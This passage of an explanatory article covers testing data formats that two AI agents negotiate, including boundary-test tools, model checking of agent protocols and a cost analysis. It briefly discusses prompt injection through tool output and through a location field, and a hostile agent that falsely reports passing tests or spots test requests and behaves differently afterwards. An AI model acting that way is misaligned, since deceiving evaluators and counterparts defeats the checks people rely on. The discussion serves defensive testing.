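The calculation doesn't apply to a hostile counterpart. An attacker who knows that one message in a billion causes trouble will send that one, so Alice has to choose tests based on what an attacker would try.

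### Tests at the edge of each rule

CornerCase, a tool by Singha and colleagues, uses GPT-5 to write boundary tests from a written standard. It divides the standard into sections and gives them to the model one at a time. The model copies out every sentence that limits what a message may contain or when a program may send it. It then reads these rules in small batches and writes tests just inside and just outside each limit.

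For a field that must lie between 0 and 255, a model might test −1, 0, 1, 254, 255 and 256. It can test rules about words in a similar way. Mail servers must accept the address "postmaster" without a domain, so the model tests that address and two that a server should refuse, "postmaste" and "postmaster@".

CornerCase then sends each test to several implementations and records any difference in their responses:

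| Protocol | Implementations | Rules found | Tests | Tests with differing responses | Cases left after automatic sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMTP (email) | 5 | 177 | 630 | 526 | 54 |
| DNS (domain names) | 10 | 65 | 213 | 156 | 23 |
| BGP (routing between networks) | 3 | 28 | 98 | 64 | 20 |
| HTTP (web addresses) | 5 | 239 | 757 | 297 | 42 |
| QUIC (opening a secure connection) | 15 | 136 | 328 | 16 | 5 |

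People reviewed the remaining cases to identify the 42 reported bugs, 18 of which developers have fixed. For instance, the web server h2o redirected a request for a path containing an encoded null byte to what was effectively the same path, which could send a client into a loop. The routing program GoBGP accepted a route that already contained its own group's identifier, although the standard requires routers to reject such routes to prevent loops.

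Singha and colleagues also gave GPT-5 a whole standard in one prompt and asked for tests directly. For SMTP, this produced 25 tests, 20 of which exposed a difference. The full method produced far more tests, and a similar share of them (83%) exposed a difference, so its extra steps helped mainly by increasing the number of tests. For BGP, the extra steps also improved the tests, 65% of which exposed a difference, compared with 17% from the single prompt.

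The weather document fits in one prompt, so dividing it into sections would add little. Listing its rules first still seems worthwhile, because Alice can then check that every rule has a test. CornerCase wrote three to eleven tests per rule. At that rate, the types, date form and list of conditions in the weather format would have a few dozen tests.

The method has two weaknesses here. It compares implementations, and Alice and Bob have far fewer than 38. It also starts from rules written in the document, so it misses rules that a standard only implies, as Singha and colleagues acknowledge. The weather document has no sentence about unknown places, so CornerCase would have nothing to base a test on.

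### Turning an ambiguity into a test

SpecLens can supply the tests that CornerCase would miss, because it starts from what a document leaves open. In the method by Dang and colleagues, ordinary code turns the model's list of permitted behaviours into a test with four parts. For a request about an unknown place, they would look like this:

- The setup brings the program into the state where the ambiguity matters. Bob's routine has no memory, so this part is empty.
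- The trigger is the message itself, such as a request for the weather in "Atlantis".
- Each permitted behaviour becomes a branch, such as returning an error message or using the nearest place name.
- The discriminator is the observation that separates the branches. Here Alice only has to look at the reply.

In a more complicated protocol, two programs can give the same reply but end up in different states. The test then tells them apart with a later message that the two states would handle differently. A model fills in realistic names and values at the end, but it is not allowed to change the branches or the method of telling them apart.

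In 37 of the 60 cases where the two 5G systems behaved differently, the test ran exactly as SpecLens had designed it. In another 19, the trigger stayed the same and only the software that observed the result needed changes.

An agent can't pass or fail such a test, because the document permits every outcome. The test shows what the agents still need to agree on. If Bob's routine uses the nearest place name and Alice would prefer an error, they can add a sentence to the document saying which behavior is correct. The same request then becomes an ordinary conformance test.

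### Checking every sequence of messages

Some formats need several messages in a row, and errors may depend on their order. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, negotiate a format for booking taxis. Alice sends a booking and Bob reserves a taxi, but the connection drops before his reply arrives. Alice's routine then resends the booking, and Bob reserves a second taxi. Every message is valid, so testing each one on its own would not reveal the double booking.

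A model checker is a program that explores every possible sequence of events in a simplified description of a system, up to a chosen size. Alice's owner might give it the rule that one booking never leads to two taxis. The checker would find that a lost reply can break the rule and print the steps that lead to it. Alice and Bob could then add a booking number that lets Bob recognise a repeated request.

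*AgentRFC* applies this method to five fixed agent protocols: MCP, A2A, ANP, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol. It collects the rules in each protocol's documents and records whether each rule is mandatory, recommended or optional. For MCP, it extracts 37 rules from eight documents. It then converts the rules into a formal model that separates ordinary steps from those an attacker might take, and checks the model against 11 security principles, such as the principle that closing a session must also cancel its credentials.

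Five protocols and 11 principles give 55 combinations, and the checker found violations in 33 of them. Not all 33 break a protocol's own rules, because the researchers chose the principles and some go beyond what the protocols require. For example, A2A sets no limit on how an agent may pass on permissions it has received. The study classifies this as a design gap, as distinct from a conformance failure, in which software ignores a mandatory rule.

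The researchers then turned the sequences that broke a principle into 42 tests on live software. They published few details of the results because they were still reporting problems to the developers.

The category "Ambiguity-Fail" is especially relevant to negotiated formats. It covers findings where the documents don't determine a single behaviour, so whether the protocol breaks the principle depends on how someone reads them. ANP had the highest proportion of these findings.

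*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, turns each ambiguous rule into several branches, and the checker explores all of them. The paper reports 35 violations in a matrix of the same size, and the team also confirmed 12 of them in software. In one, MCP requires servers to clean tool output, but five texts with injected instructions passed through the official software kit unchanged.

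*AgentRFC* treats ANP's message format and session rules as incomplete, but the follow-up study gives both a passing result. The later study may have used fuller documentation, but the different results also show how much a finding can depend on the way researchers translate a text into a model.

Alice and Bob would face the same difficulty. If Alice's model misreads the document, its formal description may contain the same error, and the checker will then confirm that the wrong system works. The checks also cover only small cases. *AgentRFC* used two or three agents, and finding no problems with that many doesn't rule out a problem with ten. Neither study tested a format that agents had negotiated.

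### A test plan for the weather format

The following plan has one test for each kind of fault. It assumes that Alice and Bob have added the rule that a missing rain figure means "unknown", an error reply for unknown places, and a sentence defining `temperature` as the daily maximum.

| Fault | Test | Required result | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the document | Request a forecast for "Atlantis" | The agreed error reply | Alice, by asking Bob |
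| Two permitted readings | Use a test record with an average of 15 degrees and a maximum of 24 | `temperature` is 24 | Bob |
| Coding error | Give Alice's routine a reply without `precipitation` | An error, not "no warning" | Alice |
| Parser differential | Use a reply with two `precipitation` fields, 12 and 0 | Every parser rejects it | Each agent, on its own parser |
| Version drift | Repeat a few requests every month, by routine and in plain language | The same values and units | Alice, by asking Bob |
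| Hostile input | Send a location that contains an instruction to reveal other customers' requests | The same error as for "Atlantis" | Bob |
| Wrong unit on both sides | Send 12 mm through both routines | 12 comes back, so the test passes despite the fault | Both together |

The plan includes the last test as a warning that Alice needs a source outside the exchange to catch that fault. Alice could compare the number in the message with the rainfall that a public weather service reports. A month of figures at about a tenth of the measured rainfall would suggest a wrong unit.

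The original document didn't define a correct result for several of these tests. Filling in the "required result" column would have forced Alice and Bob to decide what happens for an unknown place and which temperature they meant. Making these decisions may be the most useful part of testing, and they can do it before writing any code.

### Who runs the tests?

The joint test that Chang and colleagues propose for ANP can catch mismatches that each agent would miss alone. But the same two agents choose the test data, so if neither has thought of unknown places, they won't include one such as "Atlantis" in the test.

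The white paper also does not specify who decides whether a test has passed. Alice and Bob can avoid a dispute by putting the examples in the protocol document before they write their routines. The document's hash then covers the examples, so neither agent can change a test that its code has failed without the other noticing.

Trust is a bigger problem, because Bob can report that all its tests passed without having run any, and Alice can't inspect Bob's code. Alice can send test requests and check the replies, as CornerCase does with software whose code is unavailable. But a hostile Bob might recognise these requests, answer them correctly, and behave differently afterwards. Alice can make them harder to recognise by mixing them with real requests, although a request about a nonexistent place such as Atlantis is hard to disguise.

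Mixing tests in with real requests is also awkward when requests have consequences. A test booking sends a real taxi unless Bob has a test mode, and using that mode lets Bob see which requests are tests. The test mode may also run different code from the real service.

Testing a counterpart therefore helps mainly against honest mistakes. To protect itself against a hostile counterpart, Alice should focus on testing its own routine with repeated fields, enormous numbers and text that looks like an instruction. Alice needs only a sandbox to run these tests, which don't depend on Bob's cooperation or honesty.

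Once many agents have adopted a document, an independent organisation could publish tests for it and label them with the document's hash. This would provide some of the outside checking that fixed protocols have. It wouldn't help with a format that only Alice and Bob use, and somebody would have to pay for the work.

### Does testing use up the savings?

Agora's published costs give a rough break-even point for a tested format, though they date from 2024. Marro and colleagues spent $0.043 negotiating the weather format and writing both routines, compared with $0.020 for each exchange in plain language. If exchanges through the routines incur no model costs and testing adds *T* dollars, the format pays for itself after (0.043 + *T*) / 0.020 uses, rounded up.

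The table applies this formula to several levels of testing. The costs in the second and last rows are assumptions, and the SpecLens row uses that tool's cost of $0.08 to $0.38 per finding on the 5G standards:

| Testing | Added cost | The format pays for itself by |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | the 3rd use |
| A model writes a set of tests, and code runs them | $0.043 | the 5th use |
| 20 comparisons with plain-language answers | $0.40 | the 23rd use |
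| A SpecLens search that produces ten findings | $0.80 to $3.80 | the 43rd to 193rd use |
| A person reviews the format for 15 minutes at $60 an hour | $15 | the 753rd use |

If Alice uses a format every day, basic testing still leaves most of the saving intact. The same seems true of Marro and colleagues' network of 100 agents, which spent about $1.76 on negotiating formats and writing routines. If testing had doubled that amount, the total would have been $9.43, still about a quarter of what plain language cost.

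Cheaper models wouldn't change the first four rows much, because they would lower the cost of both plain-language exchanges and writing tests. They would make the last row worse, since a person's time would cost the same while each exchange saved less. Human review is also hard to avoid entirely. Singha and colleagues found that once a model writes the tests, most of the work is deciding which differences matter.

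Agents that share a finished format can also share its tests, which reduces the cost of testing per agent. Each new adopter would still have to run the tests, because its model writes a new routine, but running them costs almost nothing. If Alice expects to use a format only ten times, she can justify a handful of tests written by a model. If a wrong answer would be expensive enough to need more tests than that, plain language is probably cheaper.
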